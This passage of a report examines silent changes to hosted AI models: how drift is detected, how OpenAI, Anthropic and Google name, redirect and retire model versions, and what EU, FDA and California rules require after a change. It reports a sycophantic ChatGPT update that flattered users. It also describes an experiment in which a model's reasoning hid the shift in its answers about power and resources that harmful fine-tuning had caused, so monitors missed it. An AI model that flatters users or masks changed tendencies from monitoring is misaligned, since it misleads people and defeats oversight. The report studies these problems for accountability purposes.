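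In Kaplan's own null test, two runs of the same model typically differed by about three percentage points on the questions about power and resources. He then measured what size of change the instrument could detect by fine-tuning two small open-weight models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. For the questions about power and resources, that was about 3 points for a model that nearly always answered well, and 6.5 to 11 points when the answers varied more. For the harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a model could start complying with one more request in ten without the test reliably detecting it. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the tested models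 rather than the labeling, so extra questions would help more than a better judge.

One model Kaplan tested can reason before it answers. After training in which three-quarters of the medical answers were harmful, it scored only 1.2 points lower on the power questions than the same model trained on correct answers, a difference well within the noise. When Kaplan switched its reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. The training had changed the model, but reasoning kept the change out of its answers, so a monitor that used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have reported no drift.

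This could matter when a provider changes how long a model thinks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026. But in Kaplan's model, even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, so a modest cut might have made little difference. The risk is larger for customers who read a test result obtained with reasoning on and then switch it off to save money. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger models.

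Kaplan did not test the instrument on a closed model or on a real update by a provider. The instrument can also detect drift only in the kinds of behavior its questions cover. OpenAI's own score for conversations about delusions and mania rose by 65 points between August and October 2025, many times the smallest change the instrument can detect. But none of the instrument's three question sets is about delusions, so it could have missed that change completely.

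## Version names, change notices and retirement at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Outside tests can show that a service changed, but customers also need to know what the provider promised not to change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish rules on which model names stay fixed, how they announce changes and how long old models remain available. These rules mostly concern the API. By late 2026 they were fairly detailed about weights and retirement dates, but much vaguer about safeguards and the serving stack.

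### Names that stay fixed and names that move

Anthropic's rule is the most precise. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, every model name in its API has referred to a single snapshot, whether or not the name includes a date, and an updated version gets a new name. Anthropic writes that it changes neither the weights nor the "configuration" of the model behind an existing name. It must define configuration narrowly, because it also says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It tells customers who notice unexpected differences in a snapshot that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause.

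The resulting differences can be large, although Anthropic describes them as minor. In July 2026 it put a stricter classifier on Claude Fable 5 and kept the name, as its rules allow. The model's score on Mercor's test of diagnosing software faults was 19 points lower than in June.

For models before Claude 4.6, Anthropic also offered undated aliases. In October 2025, it wrote that it typically moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, and it recommended dated names for finished products.

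OpenAI usually puts a date in a snapshot's name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which its list of retirements pairs with the alias gpt-5. It advises customers who want consistent behavior to pin a version and run their own evaluations. Pinning isn't always possible, since the list shows no dated version of gpt-5.3-codex, and gpt-5-chat-latest had none either.

OpenAI has also described snapshots in terms of behavior rather than weights. In 2023 it promised not to change a pinned snapshot in ways that would affect its outputs. In the forum thread *Model comparison pages*, a developer quoted a later statement that "performance and behavior remain consistent". Taken literally, this is a broader promise than Anthropic's. The developer called it untrue and accused OpenAI of "stealth changes" to versioned models. Chauvin and colleagues found no large changes on OpenAI's endpoints in 2025, but their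 method could have missed smaller ones.

Google sorts its model names into four kinds. A stable name points to a specific model, and Google writes that stable models "usually don't change". Google redirects a "latest" name with every release, and the name can point to an unfinished model. In January 2026, for example, Google switched gemini-pro-latest to gemini-3-pro-preview. Google does not promise stability for experimental names. It allows the use of preview names in finished products and promises at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing one, but it does not state whether the model behind the name can change before the withdrawal.

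| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Dated names | Dated names; from Claude 4.6 on, undated names too | Stable names, with the word "usually" |
| Names that can move | Undated names paired with a dated one; "chat-latest" names | Undated names for models before 4.6 | "Latest" names; in practice, some preview and stable names too |
| What should stay the same | A snapshot's outputs, by the 2023 promise | Weights | Not specified |
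| Notice before an alias moves | No set period | No set period | Two weeks, by email |
| Notice before retirement | Six months; three for specialized variants; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days | Two weeks for previews; varies for stable models |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Often go to a newer model |

None of the three companies promises in these documents to give notice before changing a classifier, a router or the serving stack. OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates applies to the models in ChatGPT.

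### How much notice customers get

OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire, and it publishes the shutdown date in a form that software can check. It may retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI's page on model retirement promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but the November edition omits that sentence.

OpenAI does not always give the full six months' notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o, and those of GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, the minimum for specialized variants, although these appear to be ordinary models. OpenAI gives no reason on the page. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 got six months' notice.

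Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists every retirement since 2024. Two announcements in the first half of 2025 gave customers about six months' notice. The six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 gave 60 to 62 days, so Anthropic now treats its minimum notice period as the normal one. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, such as June 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5. Customers can therefore plan more than 60 days ahead, at least during a model's first year.

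Anthropic emails retirement warnings to customers with active deployments on its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they operate, so two hospitals using the same Claude snapshot through different providers could lose it on different days.

People who use ChatGPT itself have no fixed notice period. According to its release notes, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. When it withdrew GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models, so one conversation could contain answers from two models. OpenAI acknowledges in *What to expect when models change* that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect people's workflows.

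### A dated Gemini name that moved

On April 4, 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. A customer used to OpenAI's names would probably have assumed from the date that the model would not change. On May 6, Google released a newer preview, whose name ended in 05-06, and announced in its changelog that the older name would now point to it. The changelog contains no earlier warning. By June 26, Google was sending requests for both names to the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November, it scheduled both names for shutdown on December 2.

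| Dates in 2025 | Model that answered to the 03-25 name | Days |
|---|---|---|
| April 4 to May 5 | The original preview | 32 |
| May 6 to June 25 | The 05-06 preview | 51 |
| June 26 to December 1 | The finished Gemini 2.5 Pro | 159 |

If Google made the switches and the shutdown on the announced dates, the name matched its model for 32 of 242 days. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example had tested its chatbot on the 03-25 preview in April. In July its software would still have requested and recorded that name, but patients would have been getting answers from a model two versions newer. Google described the May version as better at code and at function calling, which lets a model operate other software. The pharmacists could not have learned from that description whether the chatbot's answers about medicines had changed.

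Google announced this change where developers would look, so it was not silent in the strict sense. Google had also labeled the model a preview. But it announced the change on the day of the switch, which left no time for testing, and the older preview was no longer available under its own name for comparison.

In August 2026, a developer asked a similar question on Google's forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* The developer's software sent the model 33 one-second audio clips at a time and asked for a category and a score for each. Its settings, including a temperature of zero, had not changed since April 15, but over a few days the answers had become less consistent. The developer asked whether Google had swapped the model between July 6 and August 6.

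Google's changelog lists no change to that model in those weeks, and the post contains no measurements, so the report is unconfirmed. Answers can vary at temperature zero even when nothing has changed. The changelog's July 21 entry may be relevant, though. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash that day and deprecated the temperature setting. If Google also stopped applying the setting to the older preview, that model's answers would have become more random without any change in its weights, but the changelog has no record of this. The developer had good reason to ask, since Google had redirected the previous preview, gemini-3-pro-preview, in March.

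### Redirected names and failed requests

Google has since redirected stable names too. The table combines Google's changelog with entries copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The notice period runs from the first warning in the changelog to the switch, though some customers may have received an earlier email.

| Name requested | Model that answers | Switch in 2026 | Notice |
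|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-pro-preview | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | March 9 | 11 days |
| gemini-3.7-flash | gemini-3.8-flash | October 8 | None |
| gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-3.6-flash | October 8 | None |
| gemini-2.5-pro | gemini-3.8-flash | December 1 | 29 days |
| gemini-2.5-flash | gemini-3.5-flash-lite | December 1 | 29 days |
| gemini-4-argon | gemini-4-carbon | December 15 (planned) | 14 days |

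Google gave 11 days' notice for gemini-3-pro-preview, less than the two weeks it promises for previews. Stable names have not lasted long either. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on August 13 and redirected it eight weeks later, and gemini-4-argon will have lasted nine weeks. Google gave customers more time with Gemini 2.0 Flash, announcing its June shutdown more than three months ahead.

A general assurance that a model will remain available can be unreliable, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On September 18, 2026, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. It deprecated two of them 45 days later. Requests for 2.5 Pro now go to a model from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. Google warned that the new model handles some settings differently, so some older software could fail, while other software could keep running on a model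 its owner had never tested.

OpenAI and Anthropic instead refuse requests that use a retired name. Google's separate cloud platform typically returns an error too, according to Google Cloud. A redirect is easier on customers who missed the notice. If requests were refused, the hospital's chatbot would give patients no answers until somebody changed the model name. With a redirect, patients would still get answers, quite possibly better ones, but the hospital would have no evidence about their quality and might not realize it needed any.

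For research, an error is clearly better than a redirect to another model. A script that runs a benchmark on gemini-2.5-pro today will collect answers from gemini-3.8-flash and may record them under the older name. If the score differs from a published one, the researcher could easily conclude that the original result was wrong or that Gemini 2.5 Pro had changed.

### What retirement does to evidence

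On March 20, 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its early family of models for writing code, that it would shut the models down on March 23, which left researchers three days to finish any experiments under way. OpenAI's records also list a shutdown date of January 4, 2024 for the most capable version, code-davinci-002, so some form of access apparently continued after March. Since the January shutdown, nobody outside OpenAI has been able to rerun a study of that version.

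Retiring a model does not make published results about it false, and other researchers can still reanalyze any saved answers. But they can no longer test the model on new questions, the way Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on composite numbers.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept dated snapshots in the API, so some research on GPT-4o could continue. However, those snapshots were not the versions most people had used. The alias that tracked the ChatGPT version, chatgpt-4o-latest, closed four days later. OpenAI's retirement lists contain no general GPT-4o snapshot dated after November 2024, which suggests that the 2025 ChatGPT versions, including the sycophantic one, never got dated names. Researchers who wanted to study that sycophancy would have had no public version to test.

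The delusion audit of October 2025 can no longer be repeated either. Its website tests became impossible to rerun in February 2026, and so did the last of its API tests on July 23, when OpenAI shut down gpt-5-chat-latest. Anyone investigating why the August and October results differed now has only the transcripts.

A provider can make a test impossible to repeat by changing the API, even while the snapshot is still available. On October 21, 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API for every model, so a script that sets the temperature to zero now gets an error in that version. Older versions still accept the setting for models before Claude 4.7, so researchers can use those versions for now. The removal also limits monitoring with border inputs, which needs a temperature at or near zero.

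Users have to move to a model they have not tested. The notice period is valuable mainly because both models are available during it, so the hospital could send its 400 questions to both and have the pharmacists compare the answers. OpenAI recommends that customers make this kind of comparison before they switch. Sixty days is enough for 400 questions if somebody starts at once, but it is tight for an organization that must also find the staff, rewrite its prompts and get the new version approved.

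The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August 2026 OpenAI's page listed gpt-5.6-sol as the replacement for GPT-5, which was due to close in December. By November it listed gpt-6.1-sol instead. A customer who had spent the autumn testing gpt-5.6-sol did not have to start again, because OpenAI had not scheduled that model for retirement, but the test results would probably stay useful for less time than the customer had hoped. A recommended replacement can also be due for retirement itself. OpenAI's page names gpt-4o as the replacement for its Codex models, and the last dated versions of gpt-4o are due to close in January 2027.

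### Preserved weights

Anthropic acknowledges on its retirement page that researchers lose access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights of its models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

The commitment to preserve weights matters because Anthropic could use them to rerun an old test or let outsiders do so, and deleting them would permanently rule this out. But preserving the weights does not give outsiders access, so for now it does not help a researcher who wants to repeat a study of Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API. To repeat a test of Claude as it ran in an app, Anthropic would also need the system prompt, classifiers, routing rules and sampling code from that date. In August 2025, for example, a fault in token selection put Thai characters into English answers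 while the weights were intact, so running the same weights with today's software would not reproduce that behavior.

### The providers' reasons

All three companies retire models partly to free computing capacity. A model can answer promptly only if its weights are already loaded into the memory of suitable chips, so a rarely used model occupies machines that could serve a busier one. Its requests also arrive too rarely to be batched efficiently. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it restricted access to Gemini 2.5. OpenAI also says that newer models are safer and more capable and that it wants to concentrate its work on them.

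These reasons are plausible, but they do not force providers to withdraw models. OpenAI tells developers that they can sometimes keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. So the obstacle is often the price, which a large company might pay but a university group might not.

A cheaper compromise is to keep an old model running only for its existing users. OpenAI did this with some early GPT-4 snapshots in 2024, and Google did it with Gemini 2.5 for a few weeks in 2026. Products built on the model keep working, but a researcher who has never used it can't use it to check someone else's result.

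The better argument against rigid promises is that providers sometimes need to fix safety problems quickly. When OpenAI's monitoring detected a problem with a new version of o4-mini in June 2025, giving three months' notice before withdrawing that version would have been unreasonable. Letting customers stay on a fixed version can also preserve a fault. If OpenAI had offered a dated version of the August 2025 model behind gpt-5-chat-latest, some customers would have kept using it after the October update, although it handled conversations about delusions far worse than the updated model.

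Urgency justifies changing a model without advance notice, but the provider should still disclose the change afterwards and give the changed model a new name, since neither step prevents a quick repair. OpenAI announced the o4-mini rollback at the time. Microsoft gave its copies of the August and October chat models separate dates, so its customers could tell which one they had tested.

### Fuller version names and behavior changelogs

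Researchers and developers most often ask only for a model version that stays the same. In the forum thread *Feature Request*, a user asked OpenAI for dated snapshots of gpt-5-chat-latest so that published results would stay comparable. The user did not need to see the hidden system prompt, as long as it did not change. Another developer wrote that this model worked best for their purpose but was "really risky" to use in a product without a fixed version. A third person suggested GPT-4.1 because it had snapshots. Those snapshots are due to close in January 2027, so pinning to one would have helped only for a while.

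A dated snapshot normally identifies only the weights. In *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference*, Skelton (2026) proposes a version name that covers the whole configuration. His example for an open-weight Llama model adds codes for the number format (fp8), the serving software and its version (vllm-0.6.3), the chip (h100), the conversation template (tmpl-v2) and the safeguard (guardrail-v4). Customers could pin any part they depended on and receive a notice when another part changed.

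Skelton works for DigitalOcean, which sells hosting for AI models and would benefit if customers grew unhappy with its rivals, though he includes DigitalOcean among the hosts that often don't disclose these details. He argues that providers already track this information internally, so the obstacle to disclosure is commercial, not technical. That seems right for the serving program or a classifier's version number. Anthropic could date its faults of August 2025 almost to the hour, so it evidently keeps such records.

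His proposal for reproducibility is more demanding. The same request at temperature zero would have to produce exactly the same text for a stated period, perhaps 12 or 24 months. The provider would need to use slower numerical code whose results do not depend on batch size. It would also have to keep the same kind of chip in service, or solve the harder problem of matching results across chips. Few customers would pay for this. Most could manage with a weaker guarantee, such as a promise not to change any listed component.

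A single name for each endpoint would still not reveal some of the changes that mattered most in practice. ChatGPT's router and Fable 5's fallbacks choose a model for each request, so two answers from one endpoint can come from different configurations. To show these changes, providers would have to include an identifier with every answer. OpenAI's "fingerprint" was a limited version of this, but customers could not look up what a new value meant.

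The hospital also could not tell from a version name whether guardrail-v5 refuses more questions about doses than guardrail-v4. It would need a changelog of behavior, with test scores before and after each change. Skelton asks for changelogs covering every layer of the serving stack, but he mainly has in mind dates and affected endpoints. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum, which gives scores for the old and new versions of GPT-5 Instant, is closer to what the hospital would need. OpenAI published it 24 days after the update and for only one model, but customers could see from it which earlier results were most in doubt.

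Skelton also suggests that platforms let customers store a set of test questions and run it on a schedule, with an alert when the answers change too much. In June 2026, less than two months after his article appeared, OpenAI announced that it would close its product for running evaluations. It told customers to move their tests to Promptfoo, a separate tool, by the end of November.

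## What the law requires when an assessed system changes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write their own rules on model versions and notice of changes, and can revise them. Laws can require a company to repeat an assessment, or at least publish a new report, after a system changes. The EU and the United States have several sets of such rules, but their drafters seem to have been thinking more of physical products or major model releases than of hosted models that change every few weeks.

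### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of a medical device. Before selling such a system, its maker (the "provider", in the Act's terms) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

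An assessed system must undergo a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with its current user (European Commission, *Article 43* of the AI Act). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

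Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, and feeds it their attendance records, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version that is noticeably more or less accurate.

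The Act's wording adds to the uncertainty. Under its definition, a change must affect compliance, but *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Under the recital's wording, a new serving stack could require a new assessment before anyone had measured a difference in the answers, whereas under the definition somebody would have to find an effect first. The definition's narrower wording probably prevails, because a recital helps to interpret a law but does not override its articles.

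Changes planned in advance are exempt. Article 43 applies this to systems that continue to learn in use, provided the maker decided on the changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The definition seems broader, because it excludes foreseen changes to any system. A hospital whose chatbot counted as high-risk could therefore write into its first assessment that it would move to newer snapshots, and list the tests each one must pass. The Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be. If one sentence allowing the supplier to update the model were enough, hardly any update would require a new assessment.

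The maker is the first to decide whether a change is substantial. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including employment and education, it also assesses whether the changed system passes, with no outside body involved. National authorities can later disagree. Medical devices go through the procedures of existing product law, which often involve an independent assessor called a notified body.

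A high-risk system's instructions to users must describe planned changes. Makers must also register many high-risk systems in an EU database. But Schnurr finds that the Act contains little about how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is August 2, 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The amendment also changed parts of Article 43, but the Commission's online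 copy did not yet include the new wording.

### Model reports for general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can show they meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code whose safety chapter covers the models and not the finished systems built on them. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu says that the duties began on August 2, 2025, and that the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

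A company that signs the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, perhaps through further post-training, new tools or more computing time per answer. Serious incidents and evidence that the original tests were inaccurate can also be grounds for an update.

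If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the risk assessment and the report before releasing the changed model. If it learns of a problem later, it has a "reasonable" time to do this. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. The six-month rule is useful because it applies even if nobody notices that a particular change mattered.

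The company decides whether a change is material, and the AI Office can question that decision. The Office should receive an updated report within five business days, with a log of what changed in the report and why. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a developer who rents the model may never learn that the report changed. The AI Act separately requires model companies to keep technical documentation up to date for businesses that build on their models, but this documentation describes capabilities and limits in general terms and need not include a new score for every behavior a customer depends on.

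### Plans approved in advance for medical devices

In the United States, a company that changes a medical device may need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would be a heavy burden for software that is retrained often, so the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) describes these plans as particularly useful for devices meant to evolve over time. The final guidance, from December 2024, covers all AI-enabled device software and not just machine learning, which *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) describes as its most noteworthy departure from the draft.

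The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The plan has three parts, which describe the changes the maker intends to make, give the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it describes without a new submission for each.

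Suppose a company sells software that estimates a patient's risk of a serious complication after surgery. Its plan allows it to retrain the software once a year on new records from the same kinds of hospital. It must then test each new version on 2,000 patients whose records were not used in training. It may release the version only if the software flags at least 90% of the patients who later had a complication and wrongly flags no more than 15% of the others.

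| Change | Result | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining | Flags 92%, wrongly flags 12% | Yes |
| Yearly retraining | Flags 88%, wrongly flags 9% | No, because it fails the test |
| New function that recommends a dose of anesthetic | Good results in the company's own trial | No, because the plan does not mention it |

The company can release the first version without returning to the FDA, but it cannot release the second under the plan. The third would give the device a new use, so the company would need new permission no matter how well the function worked.

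The FDA thus decides in advance what kinds of change are acceptable, and the maker decides whether a particular version meets the conditions. The maker keeps records that the FDA can inspect, and the plan should also cover how users will learn of an update. Both sides agree on the criteria before the test results are known, so the maker has less room to dismiss a disappointing result as unimportant. The EU's exemption for planned changes works similarly, but for most high-risk uses no outside body reviews the plan.

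### California's SB 53 and the federal framework

California's SB 53, whose main duties took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its central section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

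The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could set a high threshold, and officials can't simply issue a lower one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general adjust key definitions such as "frontier model", but legislators removed that power. Large developers must still comply with the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which had called for such a transparency law, also proposed updating system cards when models are substantially modified.

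SB 53 can apply to an update that keeps the model's name if the update is substantial by the developer's own criteria, but it probably doesn't cover most routine updates. For example, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 without publishing new safety results. This would have broken the rule only if the model was a frontier model and the change met OpenAI's criteria. The law requires a new report more clearly than it requires new tests. A large developer must summarize the assessments its framework calls for, and the framework determines how much testing a modified version gets.

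The federal rules are even less likely to cover routine updates. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, summarized in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order told agencies to set a classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability. It also told them to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models above that threshold for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

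An update that made a model much better at hacking might lead a developer to offer it for review again. A change in tone or a new classifier would have no obvious connection to the threshold. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so nobody outside the process can check how it treats modified models.

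### The April 2025 GPT-4o update under these rules

When OpenAI released the April GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, only the FDA's rules were in use, and ChatGPT was not a medical device. The table shows the likely results if all the rules had applied then, both for ChatGPT and for a regulated medical chatbot built on the updated model. The second case is partly hypothetical, because reports conflict on whether the update reached the API.

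| Rules | New assessment or report for ChatGPT? | For the medical chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | Probably |
| EU, general-purpose models | Unclear, but probably not before release | No separate duty |
| FDA | No | Probably, unless a plan covered the update |
| California | Probably not | No separate duty |
| Federal framework | Almost certainly not | No separate duty |

The EU's high-risk rules would not have applied to ChatGPT because it had never had a conformity assessment. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems lack this baseline, so there is nothing to compare a modified version with. The medical chatbot would have had an assessment. A chatbot that reassures people who have stopped taking their medication is less accurate and riskier than the version its maker assessed, and the maker had not planned the change. That looks like a substantial modification,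 though the Act does not specify how large the effect must be. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, probably before the maker could have finished a new assessment.

The Code of Practice is the hardest to apply. GPT-4o may have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but OpenAI has not published the figure. The update changed the model's tendencies through post-training, which the Code gives as an example of grounds for a new report. But those grounds depend on what the company has reason to believe. OpenAI's tests had not shown a problem, but some staff were uneasy, and a regulator might or might not have considered that sufficient.

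It is also unclear whether flattery counts as a systemic risk under the Code. The closest of the four risks the Code singles out is harmful manipulation, which concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior on a large scale. ChatGPT operated on that scale, but nobody has shown that its praise for bad business ideas was strategic.

OpenAI gave the new version to some users in an A/B test before the general release. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr writes that a test inside a live service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, any new assessment would have been due before the A/B test began.

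Under SB 53, GPT-4o might not have been a frontier model, since the state's threshold is ten times the EU's. Even if it was, and even if OpenAI had considered the update substantial, the required risk summaries would not have had to mention flattery, because they concern catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that this means a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. Harm to many users in separate conversations would be hard to fit into that definition. The federal framework would have been irrelevant to flattery because it concerns hacking.

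Probably none of these rules would have required testing ChatGPT for sycophancy before the update went out. The medical chatbot would formally have had better protection, but only if its maker had found out that the model had changed.

### Building a regulated product on a hosted model

The maker of a regulated product is responsible for the whole product, including a model that another company controls. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use counts as the provider of the resulting system. If the hospital's chatbot is high-risk under the AI Act, the hospital, not OpenAI or Anthropic, would have to carry out the conformity assessment and repeat it after a substantial modification.

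Article 25 gives the hospital some help by requiring the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added the words "AI model" to the list of what such suppliers provide. But the article does not explicitly require the supplier to give notice of changes or keep a version available. The hospital would have to negotiate those terms, and a single hospital has little bargaining power with a company that serves millions of customers. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but their use would be voluntary.

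Schnurr (2026) observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that many businesses use models through a cloud company and have no direct agreement with the developer. If the hospital rented Claude through Amazon, its written agreement might be with Amazon, which would have to get the information from Anthropic.

Article 25 requires the original provider of a general-purpose system to cooperate with whoever turns it into a high-risk one. Since the 2026 amendment, this explicitly includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The separate duty to make a written agreement has no such exception, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether a provider that used the exception would still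 have to make one.

The article also leaves unclear who is responsible for changes that the hospital does not make. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. Suppose a model company installs a stricter classifier and the hospital's chatbot starts refusing questions about doses. Read literally, the rule might make the model company responsible for the chatbot. But the company may not know that the chatbot exists, so regulators seem more likely to hold the hospital responsible for noticing the change.

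The hospital can pin a snapshot, but that fixes only the weights, and only until the model company retires it. Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice might be enough for an assessment the hospital carries out itself, but it would be very short if a notified body had to take part. The hospital could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines and freeze everything, but it would have to buy the hardware and might have to accept a weaker model.

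The most practical choice for a hospital that wants to keep using a hosted model is probably to include a plan for replacing the model in the first assessment. The plan would cover a move to a new snapshot, because the hospital controls the date and can run its tests first. It would help less when the provider changes the model without changing its name, because patients would already be receiving the changed answers when the tests began. A device maker can tell the FDA how it will test a replacement model, but not how OpenAI will train one, and it is unclear whether the FDA would accept a plan without that information.

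### Broad and narrow triggers

Schnurr argues that routine changes should normally not count as substantial modifications, especially since makers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale anyway. Developers update AI systems all the time, and he argues that some would stop improving their products if every update could require a new conformity assessment. He wrote both papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could all benefit from lighter rules. The papers state that the companies bear no responsibility for the contents.

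His argument against a broad trigger for new assessments is strongest for repairs. If a formal assessment had delayed the repair of Claude's compiler fault in 2025, customers would have received bad answers for longer. A broad trigger could also produce so many assessments that makers and regulators would treat them as a formality.

A new assessment may take less work than it sounds, however. Schnurr cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which does not require makers to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect. With a language model, it is hard to know which aspects those are. Fine-tuning for one purpose can change apparently unrelated behavior, as may have happened to GPT-4 in 2023.

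The main reason to prefer a broad trigger is that a rule covering only changes that affect compliance requires someone to know the effect before deciding whether to measure it. That works for a new engine in a machine, because engineers can predict much of what will happen, but OpenAI misjudged the effect of its own GPT-4o update. The recital's "may affect" suits language models better because a maker would have to look for an effect before ruling one out.

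A change to one system can also affect others that nobody has modified. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, within an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The second program now receives estimates on a different scale from those its maker tested, and may raise alarms too late. Under a narrow rule, neither maker would have to reassess anything.

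Small changes can also add up. Suppose the hospital's chatbot passes 388 of 400 questions in its first assessment, and each of six later updates makes it fail four more. A loss of four is within the usual variation, so no single update looks substantial. After the sixth, the chatbot passes 364 questions, and its failure rate has risen from 3% to 9%. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though he warns of the extra burden. Such a check would need to compare the current system with the one originally assessed, because comparing each version only with the previous one would miss the decline.

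The AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He recommends that the guidelines give examples of changes that do and do not count, as European guidance on medical software already does, and that they cover changes to system prompts, filters and human oversight as well as to the model itself. If the AI Office follows that advice, makers will at least have to consider changes like the edits to Grok's instructions and the new classifier on Claude Fable 5, neither of which involved retraining the model.

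## When an earlier result can be carried over to a changed system

The law requires new assessments of only a few systems when they change, so most people who rely on hosted models have to decide for themselves whether earlier test results still apply.

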